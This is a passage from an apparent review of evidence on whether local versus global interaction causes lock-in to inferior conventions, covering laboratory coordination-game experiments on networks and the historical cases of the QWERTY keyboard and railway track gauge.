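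More overlap does not always help. With complete overlap, players who copy the highest earner chose the inferior option more often as the two games became more different. Raducha and San Miguel did not vary the number of neighbours under this rule, so their results do not show whether sparse layers would do better. Under best response, they found that having more neighbours made it harder for the two layers to agree.

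## Laboratory experiments that vary who plays with whom

In laboratory experiments, researchers set the payoffs and the network, but people make the choices. Unlike simulated players, who follow a rule the researcher gives them, people may think ahead, experiment or try to win their neighbours over. Most of the experiments use games like the conflict game, in which the better option is risky.

### Closed groups and rings

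Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus (1998) ran the first experiment of this kind in *Coordination and local interaction*. Players played the conflict game for 20 rounds, either in closed groups of three or on rings of eight, so everyone had two neighbours. They earned the lower of their two payoffs instead of the average. A player who chose the better option earned 90 if both neighbours did the same and 10 otherwise. A player who chose the safe option earned 80 if both neighbours did the same and 60 otherwise.

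This payoff rule makes the better option riskier. If the two neighbours choose independently, the better option is the best response only when each is at least about 80 per cent likely to choose it, compared with 70 per cent when players earn the average.

Seven of the eight closed groups reached the better convention within a few rounds, and six of those stayed there. The rings moved towards the safe convention. In a later paper that reports the same data in more detail, Berninghaus and colleagues write in the introduction that all eight rings ended on the safe convention, but their results section reports that all eight reached it at some point and only four ended there. Either way the contrast is large, since ring players chose safe 75 per cent of the time and players in closed groups did so 15 per cent of the time.

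Berninghaus and colleagues added four treatments in which players earned the average. The table shows all six treatments, each with eight separate populations. The last two columns show how many populations reached each convention at least once.

| Payoff and arrangement | Players | Neighbours | Safe choices, round 1 | Safe choices, all rounds | Reached safe | Reached better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
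| Minimum, closed group | 3 | 2 | 29% | 15% | 2 | 7 |
| Minimum, ring | 8 | 2 | 47% | 75% | 8 | 1 |
| Average, closed group | 3 | 2 | 25% | 12% | 1 | 8 |
| Average, ring | 8 | 2 | 31% | 28% | 2 | 5 |
| Average, ring | 16 | 4 | 47% | 34% | 1 | 4 |
| Average, lattice | 16 | 4 | 51% | 61% | 5 | 1 |

When players earned the average payoff, most of the disadvantage of the ring with two neighbours disappeared. Players on the ring still chose the safe action more often than those in closed groups, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). The payoff rule determined which convention was more common on the ring but hardly affected the closed groups.

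Rings with average payoffs also reached the better convention far more often than exact best response predicts. When players on a ring have two neighbours each and follow that rule, they reach the better convention only if nobody starts on safe. With 31 per cent choosing safe in the first round, the chance of that is about 5 per cent for a ring of eight players. Five of the eight rings reached the better convention and four of those stayed there, partly because many players with one neighbour on each option chose the better option anyway.

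### Is it the ring or the number of people?

The closed groups had three members and the rings had eight, so population size varied along with locality. Size alone could explain part of the difference, because a smaller group is more likely to start with everyone choosing the better strategy, and its members then need only repeat that choice. If each player chooses the better strategy with probability three quarters in the first round, all three players in a group do so 42 per cent of the time, but all eight in a ring do so only 10 per cent of the time.

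Group size matters a great deal when everyone interacts with everyone and earnings depend on the lowest choice. In a 1990 experiment by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, each player chose a number from 1 to 7. A player's earnings rose with the lowest number chosen in the group and fell with the player's own number. The best equilibrium was for everyone to choose 7, and the worst was for everyone to choose 1. In the last round, fixed pairs chose 6.4 on average, while groups of 14 to 16 chose 1.7.

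If each partner independently has a 90 per cent chance of choosing 7, a player with one partner has a 90 per cent chance that the minimum will be 7. With 14 partners, that chance falls to 23 per cent, because all of them must choose 7.

Large groups with global interaction can therefore settle on the worst option. Keser and colleagues' design did not include a closed group of eight. Under the minimum rule, each member of such a group would depend on seven others instead of two, and might well have chosen safe more often than the players on the ring did. They found that a ring of eight does worse than a trio. This is compatible with the claim about local interaction, but one would also expect it if larger populations find the better option harder to reach.

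### Eight players in both treatments

Boun My, Willinger and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Structure d'interactions et problème de coordination*, removed this confound by using groups of eight throughout. In their experiment, run in Strasbourg in 1997, 192 students played for 50 rounds. Each player met one partner per round, who could be any of the other seven under random pairing but was always one of the two adjacent players on the ring. Players knew which arrangement they were in.

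The experimenters also used three sets of payoffs, with critical shares for the better option of 0.54, 0.67 and 0.80. The conflict game's critical share of 0.7 is close to the middle value. In the mildest version, players got 50 if they matched on the better option and 30 if they matched on the safe one. If they chose differently, the safe player got 25 and the other got nothing. In the harshest version, these payoffs were 45, 40, 35 and nothing, so the better option offered little extra reward for a large risk.

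Each row of the table covers four groups. A group counts as ending on an option if at least seven of its eight members chose it in round 50. The last column gives the share of matched pairs that chose the better option, averaged over the four groups.

| Critical share of better | Partners | Chose better, round 1 | Groups ending on better | Groups ending on safe | Matched pairs on better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
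| 0.54 | Random | 81% | 4 | 0 | 99% |
| 0.54 | Ring | 91% | 4 | 0 | 94% |
| 0.67 | Random | 81% | 3 | 1 | 77% |
| 0.67 | Ring | 69% | 2 | 2 | 51% |
| 0.80 | Random | 78% | 2 | 2 | 59% |
| 0.80 | Ring | 66% | 0 | 3 | 24% |

(One ring in the last row was still evenly split at the end.)

In total, nine of the twelve groups with random pairing ended on the better option, compared with six of the twelve rings. The difference is in the claimed direction and grows as the better option becomes riskier. But if the arrangement had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 40 per cent of the time.

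The starting points explain much of the gap. Under random pairing, each of the twelve groups ended on the better option if the share choosing it in the first round was above the critical share, and on the safe option otherwise. Four of the six rings that failed to reach the better option began with two to five of their eight players choosing it. That is below the critical share for their payoffs, so they would presumably have failed under random pairing too.

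Only two rings failed from a start where random pairing would probably have succeeded. Both had a critical share of 0.80 and began with seven players choosing the better option. One ended with everyone choosing the safe option and the other ended evenly split, while both randomly paired groups that started from seven in the same game kept the better option. The experiment's clearest evidence for the claim comes from only these four groups.

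With the two milder payoff sets, six rings started with seven or eight players choosing the better strategy, and all six kept it. In two of these rings, one player chose the safe strategy in the first round but later switched, so everyone ended on the better strategy, contrary to exact best response. Results on the ring also differed significantly between the mildest and harshest payoffs, even though a player with two neighbours has the same best response under all three payoff sets.

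The rings also did not settle faster, although the theory of rare mistakes predicts that they would. In the mildest game, randomly paired groups took 18 rounds on average before at least seven players chose the same option from then on, while rings took about 42. Boun My and colleagues suggest that players with only two possible partners may have repeatedly chosen the better option to persuade them to do the same. This motive is missing from models in which players only best-respond to the previous round.

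### More neighbours under three payoff rules

Unlike these two comparisons, one by Berninghaus and colleagues changes the neighbourhood range on a ring. It compares two neighbours with four, in the treatments with average payoffs. Players with four neighbours chose the safe strategy significantly more often in the first round, but the difference disappeared after a few rounds, and the two treatments did not differ significantly over all 20 rounds.

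Theory had suggested that four neighbours would help, because a single safe player could no longer convert the people nearby. The experiment provides no evidence of this benefit but does not rule it out, because the rings with four neighbours also had sixteen players instead of eight. A drawback of larger populations could have offset a benefit of wider neighbourhoods. Most of the sixteen-player populations also had not settled by round 20.

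The effect of extra neighbours is much clearer when players' earnings are not averaged over their neighbours. Zhang and Bolton (2012), in *Social Network Effects on Coordination*, used a game that resembles buying a phone with a video-chat feature. Joining costs 100 or 130, depending on the treatment, and brings 80 for each neighbour who also joins. Staying out pays nothing. Each player had two or three neighbours, drawn anew each round from a population of eight. A quarter of the players had three neighbours in the sparser networks, and half did in the denser ones.

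Raising the average number of neighbours only slightly, from 2.25 to 2.5, had a large effect on how many players joined. In the denser networks, more than 90 per cent joined in every round, compared with roughly 50 to 70 per cent in the sparser ones. The cost of joining had no significant effect on the overall rate.

Payoffs add up across neighbours in this game, so an additional neighbour makes joining both more profitable and less risky. At either cost, joining is profitable only if at least two neighbours join. A player with two neighbours therefore needs both to join, while a player with three still profits if one refuses. Dall'Asta's simulations also showed that more links help when people need a fixed number of adopters around them rather than a fixed share.

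Players' expectations about others also mattered. Players with two neighbours faced the same payoffs in both kinds of network, but in the denser ones they joined about 95 per cent of the time. They knew how many neighbours other players were likely to have, and could expect well-connected players to join.

Under the minimum rule, extra links have the opposite effect. Hoelzemann and Li (2021), in *Coordination in the Network Minimum Game*, let players choose numbers from 1 to 7, as Van Huyck and colleagues had, but each player's earnings depended only on the lowest choice among themselves and certain others. The dependence could run in one direction, as on a production line, where workers rely on those earlier in the line but not on those later.

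Players in a chain of this kind have no inferior convention to settle on. The first player depends on nobody and does best by choosing 7, so the second does best by choosing 7 too, and so on down the line. If the first player also depends on the last, the chain becomes a loop, and everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, even if that number is 1. The table gives the average choice in groups of six in the tenth and final round. In the sparse networks each player depends on at most one other person, while in the dense ones players depend on everyone before them in the line.

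| Network of six players | No loops | One link added to close a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| Dense | 6.7 | 2.1 |

In the right-hand column, six players on a one-way ring chose 4.9 on average, while those in the dense network with loops chose 2.1. Wider interaction therefore moved players towards the inferior option in this experiment. Density did not have this effect in networks without loops, because a low choice could not travel back to the player who first made it.

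Hoelzemann and Li also varied the size of the sparse one-way ring. Groups of three, four and six chose 4.1, 4.1 and 4.9 on average, with no significant differences between them. This is some evidence against group size as the explanation for Keser and colleagues' result, at least for small rings. Larger complete groups coordinate much worse, but each new member also adds to the number of people everyone else depends on. The one-way rings suggest that coordination worsens because of these added dependencies rather than group size itself.

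In these experiments, the effect of having more neighbours depended on how payoffs were calculated. More neighbours helped when players earned the sum of their payoffs from all neighbours and joining had a fixed cost, and hurt when the worst match determined the payoff. When players earned the average, as in the conflict game and most of the theory, the number of neighbours had no detectable lasting effect.

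### The same number of neighbours in a different pattern

In Berninghaus and colleagues' experiment, comparing the lattice with the wider ring is cleaner than comparing rings of different sizes. Both networks had sixteen players with four neighbours each, and players in both treatments read the same instructions, which told them that their neighbours had other neighbours but did not describe the network.

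Players on the lattice chose safe 61 per cent of the time, significantly more than the 34 per cent on the ring. Five lattice populations reached the safe convention at some point, and only one reached the better convention. None settled on a mixture of the two options, although stable mixtures are theoretically possible on this lattice.

Since players could not see the shape of the network, it must have affected them through their neighbours' behaviour. When the researchers simulated the same decision rule on both networks, simulated players on the lattice changed their choices almost twice as often. The real players also changed more often on the lattice, and those who had seen their neighbours make many changes were more likely to choose safe. Seeing neighbours change often apparently makes the risky option less attractive.

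The ring is clustered and the lattice is not, so this result might suggest that clustering helps people reach the better option. An experiment by Cassar (2007), in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, seemed to support that. Groups of eighteen, with four neighbours per player on average, played for about 80 rounds on rings, random networks or small-world networks, in which most links are local but a few connect distant players. In all three kinds of network, most groups started with many players on the better option and ended with everyone on it, but the better option was most common in small-world networks.

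Cassar attributed the advantage of small-world networks to their clustering, which is higher than in random networks. But replacing a ring's local links with long-distance ones normally reduces clustering, so clustering alone does not explain why small-world networks did better than rings. The evidence is also weak because there were only ten groups in total.

Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, varied clustering much more sharply and found no effect on how often players chose the better option. Each player had five neighbours in a population of twenty. In one network the links were random, and clustering was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other, players formed four fully linked groups of five, with one link per player outside the group, and clustering was 0.6. Four sets of twenty students played on two versions of each kind of network, for 30 rounds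 at a time.

The critical share of the better option was two thirds, so in theory these groups were cohesive enough to keep either option, whatever the others did. In simulations of exact best response, about 31 per cent fewer players chose the better option on the random network than on the clustered one. The students showed no such difference. About 85 per cent of them chose the better option in the first round, and the share then rose to nearly 100 per cent on both networks.

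Clustering still had some effect. In two of the eight clustered populations, Antonioni and colleagues found at least one group almost entirely on safe and another almost entirely on better during the last five rounds. Close-knit groups can therefore hold on to an inferior option in the laboratory as well as in theory, but few could do so here because so many people started on the better option.

Frey, Corten and Buskens (2012), in *Equilibrium selection in network coordination games*, also found no effect of structure. They used networks of six players, most of whom could see what everyone was doing and where they were in the network. Most groups settled on the better option whatever the network, and people who had already played the game did so very quickly. However, when nearly every group settles on the better option, an experiment is unlikely to detect whether some networks make this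 harder.

A network can determine who communicates with whom as well as who plays with whom, and the structure that is best for one may not be best for the other. Charness, Feri and colleagues let players communicate before choosing, in networks of eight players with four neighbours each. Messages spread faster in networks without clustering. Even a restricted form of communication worked quite well in a game like the stag hunt, but it had little effect in a harder game whose best outcome was not an equilibrium.

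### Complete groups and the freedom to refuse

Groups in which everyone plays everyone do not always reach the better option, even when fairly small. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2021), in *Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem*, had groups of six play for 30 rounds. Two players earned 95 each if both chose the better option and 75 each if both chose the safe one. If their choices differed, the safe player earned 90 and the other earned 5. The critical share of the better option was therefore 0.93, so choosing it made sense only if a player expected all five others to do the same.

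Among nine complete groups, 54 per cent of pairings matched on safe and 33 per cent on better. Safe, the inferior option, became more common over time as players who had at first failed to match began matching on it. When payoffs are risky enough, global interaction produces the outcome that the claim attributes to local interaction.

In nine other groups, players could decide each round whom to play with, and a pair played only if both agreed. The share of pairings in which both players chose better rose to 72 per cent, and in only 12 per cent did both choose safe. Links were free, and in that case Watts and Jackson's model predicts that everyone links to everyone and ends up choosing safe.

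When a partner had just chosen the safe option, players who chose the better one excluded that partner 23 per cent of the time, while players who chose the safe option almost never excluded anyone. If the partner was going to choose the safe option again, the player lost 5 points by excluding them and the partner lost 90. Many excluded players switched to the better option, and others then agreed to play with them again. By the end, almost all pairs were playing, so the network was much like the complete one in which other groups had failed.

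### How far these results support the claim

In both direct comparisons of a ring with a less local arrangement, players on the ring settled on the safe action more often. The difference was large when mismatches were penalised especially heavily (under the minimum rule or with a critical share of 0.80) and small or absent otherwise. These results support the claim somewhat for risky games, although the strongest difference comes from comparing eight people with three.

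The lack of significant differences elsewhere is weak evidence that structure does not matter. With four groups in each cell, Boun My and colleagues could obtain a significant result only if the groups' results in one treatment hardly overlapped with those in the other. *Effects of Network Characteristics on Reaching the Payoff-Dominant Equilibrium in Coordination Games* reviews experiments and finds no consistent evidence that network structure affects which convention people reach. It suggests that low statistical power may be part of the reason.

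These experiments provide little evidence about neighbourhood range itself. Berninghaus and colleagues compared two neighbours with four, but none of these experiments widens the neighbourhood step by step in a population of constant size until everyone plays everyone. They also don't test the reverse prediction for the upgrade game, in which a ring should help people abandon an inferior option. In the games they used, the better option was nearly always the risky one.

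Another limit of this evidence is that in most treatments, more than half the players chose the better option in the first round, before they had any history together. The experiments therefore show which convention a new group forms. They don't test whether a group that has already settled on the inferior option can switch to the better one.

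## Laboratory experiments on revising choices and leaving a worse option

On a large ring where everyone has ten neighbours, players of the conflict game end up in the long run on the safe option if they play best responses, and on the better option if they copy the highest earner they can see. The network and payoffs are the same in both cases, so the prediction depends on how people revise their choices, which experimenters can observe directly.

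### Best response on a ring of twenty

Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, arranged 20 students in a ring and gave each four neighbours, two on either side. The students chose red or blue in each of 150 rounds. They earned one unit for every neighbour who chose the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing their own favourite. Favourites alternated between red and blue around the ring. Students saw their neighbours' previous choices but not what anyone else earned, so they could not copy a high earner.

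Across this experiment and a second one on a different network, with 260 students in total, 96 per cent of choices were best responses to the previous round. This figure somewhat overstates how well the best-response rule explains the choices, because Mäs and Helbing deliberately withheld the information that other rules need, and because once a population has settled, someone who repeats their last choice is also playing a best response. Antonioni and colleagues found that students in their experiment did not follow pure best response. Their simulations matched the students' behaviour once they included the rule the students actually used.

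In Mäs and Helbing's second network, all four of a player's neighbours had the opposite favourite colour. If everyone starts on their favourite and then always plays a best response, they all switch at the same time and never match. The students did not stay in this cycle for long, and all three groups with a bonus of 1 quickly agreed on one colour. People seem to stop playing best responses when doing so is obviously failing.

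The ring also tests whether local interaction helps a population leave an inferior state. With a bonus of 1, it is an equilibrium for everyone to choose their own favourite colour and earn 3. Everyone would earn more if all chose the same colour, with 5 for those who liked it and 4 for the others. Players who never made mistakes would stay split, but two well-placed mistakes are enough to start a move to one colour. All three rings with this bonus moved to one colour early and stayed with it. With a bonus of 3, the split pays everyone 5, while a shared colour would pay half the players 4. All three rings with this bonus stayed split, as a model of best response with random mistakes had predicted.

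This is good evidence for the theory that a few mistakes can spread quickly on a ring. It is less direct evidence about lock-in, because the inferior state was a mixture of two options instead of a convention, and there was no complete population for comparison.

### Cheap mistakes and deliberate ones

In *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, Mäs and Nax (2016) analysed mistakes, the 4 per cent of choices that were not best responses. Students made fewer mistakes when a mistake would reduce their payoff by more. The logit curve that Mäs and Helbing fitted to the data implies a mistake rate of 18 per cent when the loss is one unit, 1 per cent when it is three, and about one in 1,800 when it is five. This favours logit choice over models in which every mistake is equally likely. Mistakes also varied with the payoffs players had received, in a way that suggests trial and error,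 and some players made more mistakes than others.

An overall error rate of 4 per cent does not show that populations are noisy enough to change convention quickly. Kreindler and Young's results on fast change require an initial error rate of 5 per cent, meaning the rate at which players leave a convention on their own. On the ring with a bonus of 1, a player who does this loses three units if they dislike the prevailing colour and five if they like it. The fitted curve therefore puts the initial error rate at about 1 per cent or less.

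In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) ran twelve sessions, each with 20 students who played 200 rounds. In each round, everyone interacted with everyone else and earned the average payoff. The students belonged to two groups with different favourites. Matching on a player's favourite paid 57 to 80 points, depending on the group and the game. Matching on the other option paid 20 to 43, and a mismatch paid nothing. After each round, players learned how many people had chosen each option and their own earnings.

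Over 92 per cent of choices were best responses. Players deviated less often when the best response paid more, but the payoff from the alternative made no difference. Lim and Neary take this as evidence against logit choice, in which only the gap between the two payoffs matters. Their results may conflict less with those of Mäs and Nax than they appear to, because each player who joins an option in this game raises its payoff and lowers the other's, which makes the effects of the two payoffs hard to separate. When Lim and Neary pooled the sessions of each game, the effect of the best-response payoff was significant in only one of the three games.

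If people make fewer mistakes when they earn more, that fits Bergin and Lipman's suggestion that success discourages players from experimenting, which would favour the better convention in the conflict game. But their argument requires the ratio between mistake rates to keep growing as mistakes become rarer, and no laboratory experiment at ordinary levels of noise can show that.

Many of the departures from best response in Lim and Neary's sessions were deliberate. Group members departed between 1 and 9 per cent of the time when the best response was their group's favourite option, and between 13 and 79 per cent of the time when it was the option they disliked. A player who had just departed from best response did so again in the next round about half the time, compared with 3 or 4 per cent for other players. In exit surveys, some students said they had wanted to signal their unhappiness.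 Mäs and Nax found little clustering of departures over time, although Mäs and Helbing describe individual students who held out for their favourite colour.

This matters for the theory because the long waits in complete populations come from multiplying many small, independent probabilities. Players who keep deviating on purpose are much more likely to be off the convention at the same time. Intentional deviations can also lead to a different long-run convention from unintentional ones, as Hwang, Lim and colleagues show for games about dividing gains in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*. In the conflict game, everyone on the safe convention would rather be on the better one, so deliberate deviations should favour the better option.

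### Copying people who earn more

Friedman, Huck and colleagues point out that imitation is attractive when people know little about their situation but can see what others do and how well it works. In *Imitation*, Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005) created those conditions in a market game, not a coordination game. Their 162 students played in threes for 60 rounds, with new partners each round, and chose among five actions without knowing the payoff table. Some saw the actions and earnings of their two opponents, some saw those of players in the same role in other groups, and some saw both.

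Students played the previous round's most successful action between 33 and 41 per cent of the time, depending on what they could see. Between 27 and 42 per cent of choices were experiments, meaning actions that nobody in view had just used. When students did choose an action they had just observed, between 76 and 89 per cent of those choices fitted the rule of copying the highest earner or keeping the same action. About a tenth of the students followed that rule in more than 80 per cent of all their decisions.

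Students did copy others, as the imitation models assume, but they were more likely to do so when the gap in earnings was large. This weakens the models' results for the better option. In the conflict game with ten neighbours, the better option starts to spread when safe players copy someone who earns 82 while the best safe player earns 80, and people might well ignore a difference that small. A rule in which copying depends on the gap is also closer to the replicator rule, under which Raducha and San Miguel found that the risk-dominant option wins on random networks.

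The students also imitated their direct opponents more readily than people they were not playing against, but Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer's result for players who see beyond their own partners requires a safe player to imitate someone outside the neighbourhood. Whom the students could see still affected their profits, which averaged 605 over the last 30 rounds when they saw their opponents and 805 when they saw others in their own role. This difference supports the theorists' distinction between the range of interaction and the range of information.

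Best response described players' choices well in the experiment where they could not see others' earnings, and imitation did so in the experiment where they did not know the payoffs. Neither experiment shows which rule people prefer when they can use both in a coordination game.

### Staying with an outdated norm

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) let groups settle on a good option and then made it the inferior one. In most conditions, 20 students each chose blue or green in every round and met one random partner. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every group settled on it. Then players' preferences changed at random times until everyone earned more from green. All players knew this would happen and how fast.

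Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the whole group had chosen the other colour. The first players to leave blue therefore paid the most. Let b be the extra payoff from a player's preferred colour, p the largest penalty and x the share of others on green. If the penalty is proportional to the share choosing the other colour, a green player expects to lose p(1 − x)² and a blue player px². For someone who prefers green, the two colours are equally good when

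b = p(1 − x)² − px² = p(1 − 2x),

which gives the researchers' formula for the critical share, x = 0.5 − 0.5b/p.

In the baseline condition the critical share was 43 per cent, and a lone green player faced a penalty about seven times the extra payoff from green. Like the new option in the upgrade game, green was both better once everyone preferred it and risk-dominant, since 43 per cent is below one half. None of the six baseline groups adopted green. According to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a later summary by the same researchers, the share of players who left blue never exceeded 20 per cent.

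Interaction in this experiment was global, because players were paired at random within one group and penalties depended on the whole group, yet every baseline group ended up on the inferior option. This contradicts the claim that global interaction avoids lock-in. It agrees with the theory of waiting times, in which a large complete population that starts on the old option of the upgrade game stays there.

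The other conditions changed the payoffs, the information or the size of the group:

| Condition | Critical share of green | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players choose the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Ten players instead of twenty | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |
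| Reward for early movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Public information on preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |

Andreoni and colleagues explain the results in the first four rows with a model in which each person switches once enough others have, and some are willing to go first because they expect to speed up the change. In this model, change is almost certain when the critical share is below 35 per cent and quickly becomes unlikely above it. The model matched the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups. By that standard, players would adopt the upgrade game's new option, whose critical share of one third is just under the threshold, but would not adopt the conflict game's better option, whose critical share is 70 per cent. The comparison is rough because neither game has a penalty that grows with the size of the majority.

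Players who could choose the penalty themselves made matters worse by raising it over time, apparently to avoid the cost of a messy transition. They were especially likely to raise it after a costly mismatch of their own.

The poll and the public information left the critical share at 43 per cent, yet nine of the twelve groups in those two conditions changed (VoxEU's summary gives ten). Players who only respond to the last round's choices would have no reason to react to a poll, so these players evidently used it to predict what others would do next.

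### Why some groups move and others do not

Lim and Neary's complete populations moved between equilibria far more often than the baseline groups did, from 5 to 27 times a session. In one of their games, all four sessions began close to a split where each group played its favourite and the two groups earned 30 and 28 points. Both groups would have earned more at either convention, and the populations eventually moved to one.

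Leaving that split was easy, however. Each option already had about half the players, and three more choosing either one were enough to make it everyone's best response. A player in the larger group who switched alone lost about a third of their payoff. In the baseline groups of Andreoni and colleagues, nobody chose green at first, about nine of the 20 players had to switch, and the first to do so incurred the full penalty. Both populations interacted globally, so the range of interaction cannot explain the difference. It can be explained by how many players had to switch and how much they lost by switching.

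Accidents alone would rarely have changed the outdated norm. If each of 20 players had left blue independently at Lim and Neary's average rate of 7.6 per cent, at least six would have done so in the same round, enough for a critical share of 30 per cent, about once in 340 rounds. The nine needed for a share of 43 per cent would have done so about once in 150,000 rounds. Yet all six groups with the 30 per cent share changed within sessions of less than 75 minutes, because some players left blue on purpose and kept to green while others switched. These instigators tended to be more tolerant of risk and less inclined to conform. Even in groups that changed, most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed on blue throughout.

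### Twenty players for an hour

Lim and Neary accept that no experiment can test a long-run outcome that takes unlimited time to arrive. The mistake rate in their sessions also fell over the 200 rounds. If it kept falling, a population might settle permanently on its current convention before the long-run prediction had time to apply.

Experiments with groups of 20 also provide little evidence about large populations, for which the explanations of change make different predictions. If change depends on independent mistakes, the wait for it in a fully connected population grows exponentially with population size. If it depends on a certain proportion of people being willing to go first, size should hardly matter. Andreoni and colleagues simulated their model and found that its predictions varied little once a group had ten members. In their experiment, groups of ten changed three times out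 of six, while the baseline groups of 20 never did. But if size had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would appear about 18 per cent of the time.

None of these experiments starts groups on an inferior convention and then varies the neighbourhood range. If penalties depended only on a player's neighbours, two adjacent players could switch a whole ring with k = 1 to an option with a critical share of 43 per cent, whereas a randomly paired group of 20 would need about nine. Andreoni and colleagues list the effect of network structure among the questions their method could answer next.

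## Field and historical cases

Historical cases cover far larger populations and longer periods than laboratory experiments, but researchers did not assign the networks or payoffs. A case is evidence of lock-in only if the surviving option was worse than an available alternative and people gained from matching one another. To use it as evidence about neighbourhood range, researchers must also know whom each person needed to match.

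### The QWERTY keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the QWERTY keyboard layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of an early typewriter so that its typebars would clash less often. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival typewriters without typebars did not need the arrangement. Some of them used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

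David attributes QWERTY's victory to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. Typists wanted to learn the layout most offices had, and offices wanted the machines most typists could use. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars therefore began to offer QWERTY as an option. David concludes that competition led the industry to standardise too early on "the wrong system".

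Typists and offices clearly gained when the typists' training matched the offices' keyboards. In David's account, their interaction was close to global, since typists responded to the stock of machines in the whole market and buyers responded to the stock of typists. If QWERTY is inferior, the case counts against the claim that global interaction prevents lock-in.

Economists disagree about whether QWERTY is inferior. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a rival layout in 1932, and David cites US Navy experiments in which its greater efficiency repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web page on the layout's history, gives Dvorak's figures for a 1944 Navy study of fourteen typists. They took an average of 52 hours of training to regain their old speed, and were 74 per cent faster by the end. Part of this gain may have come from practice,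 because the study compares the same typists before and after long training.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. Three of the ergonomic studies they cite do show small advantages for Dvorak, which Kay (2011) lists in *Separating Myth from Probability* as 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent.

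Whether a trained typist should switch to Dvorak depends on how much faster it is. If it is 74 per cent faster, each hour of typing saves 0.74 hours, so 52 hours of retraining are recovered after about 70 hours, close to David's ten days. If it is 5 per cent faster, recovering them takes 1,040 hours, or six months of full-time typing. Beginners have no old habit to unlearn, so even a 5 per cent gain would be worth having if the machines they were going to use had the new layout. On the ergonomic figures, QWERTY is therefore slightly inferior for new typists, and trained typists have little reason to switch.

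A keyboard layout can become the standard through historical accident without being much worse than its rivals. Kay's evidence on QWERTY's origins and evolution supports David's historical argument, although the ergonomic studies suggest that the resulting loss was small.

Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 article by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who tested whether participants in laboratory markets would stay with an inferior product, as typists are said to have done with QWERTY. They found no examples. However, Andreoni and colleagues' baseline groups all stayed with an outdated norm, so the result depends on the payoffs and on how the group starts.

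Most typists still use QWERTY, but their reason for staying has changed, because anyone with their own computer can now switch layouts alone. Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) describes someone who gave up on Dvorak because they would have had to load drivers onto every other Windows machine they used. For that person, the relevant neighbourhood is a few shared computers rather than the whole market for typists.

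### Railway track gauge

The neighbourhood is much clearer for railways, because records show which lines met. Ordinary trains cannot run between lines with different gauges (the distance between the rails), so workers have to move the freight to other wagons or change the wheel sets.

Puffert (2001), in *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, traces the most common railway gauge to George Stephenson. Stephenson had used 4 feet 8 inches on mining railways near Newcastle, and he kept that gauge, with half an inch added, for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Engineers elsewhere copied Stephenson, and nearly 60 per cent of the world's railways now use his gauge.

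Most railway engineers today would prefer a somewhat broader gauge, but they do not think the loss is large. Puffert sees the diversity of gauges as the main cost. In *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* (2000), he identifies nine regions with their own standard gauges by the mid-1860s. Some of these standards arose by accident. An Ohio railway bought a surplus locomotive, reportedly because its promoters liked the whistle, and built its track to fit. Later lines connected to this railway, and its 4-foot-10-inch gauge spread through most of the state.

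In 1865, a train starting from an average point on the North American network could reach only 18 per cent of the continent's track without a break of gauge. By 1890, it could reach 90 per cent. The regions had been in what Morris calls co-existence, not lock-in, although nearly everyone could gain from a common gauge.

Lines interacted both locally and globally, because each exchanged traffic with its immediate neighbours and with every line it could reach through them. Puffert models this as a grid of 256 lines, each with six neighbours and two possible gauges. A line gains 1 for each neighbour with the same gauge and another 0.08 for each line in its connected common-gauge network. Six matching neighbours therefore add 6, and a network that covers the whole grid adds about 20 more. The lines are built in random order, and then any line may convert if its gain would exceed the conversion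 cost of 10.

| Version of the model | Runs ending with a single gauge |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.8% |
| Four neighbours instead of six | 56.5% |
| No extra benefit from immediate neighbours | 76.0% |
| No benefit from the size of the network | 1.0% |
| Conversion costs half as much | 91.2% |
| Conversion costs half as much again | 46.7% |

When railways consider only their immediate neighbours, they almost always end up with a patchwork of regional standards, although about 90 per cent of neighbouring pairs still match. A single gauge usually results from concern for the wider network. The effect of moving from six neighbours to four is harder to interpret because payoffs in this model add up across neighbours, so fewer neighbours also means a smaller total benefit from matching.

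All lines can end up on a gauge that most builders don't prefer. This happened in about 5 per cent of runs when the builders of three quarters of new lines preferred the other gauge. Puffert also tested a change of opinion partway through construction. The first lines all used the broad gauge, but all later builders preferred the narrow gauge, as strongly as they valued having five neighbouring lines on the same gauge. The narrow gauge ended up on an average of 57 per cent of lines if 64 of the 256 lines existed when opinion changed, but only 28 per cent if 72 did. Eight more early lines could therefore keep most of the network on a gauge that new builders no longer wanted.

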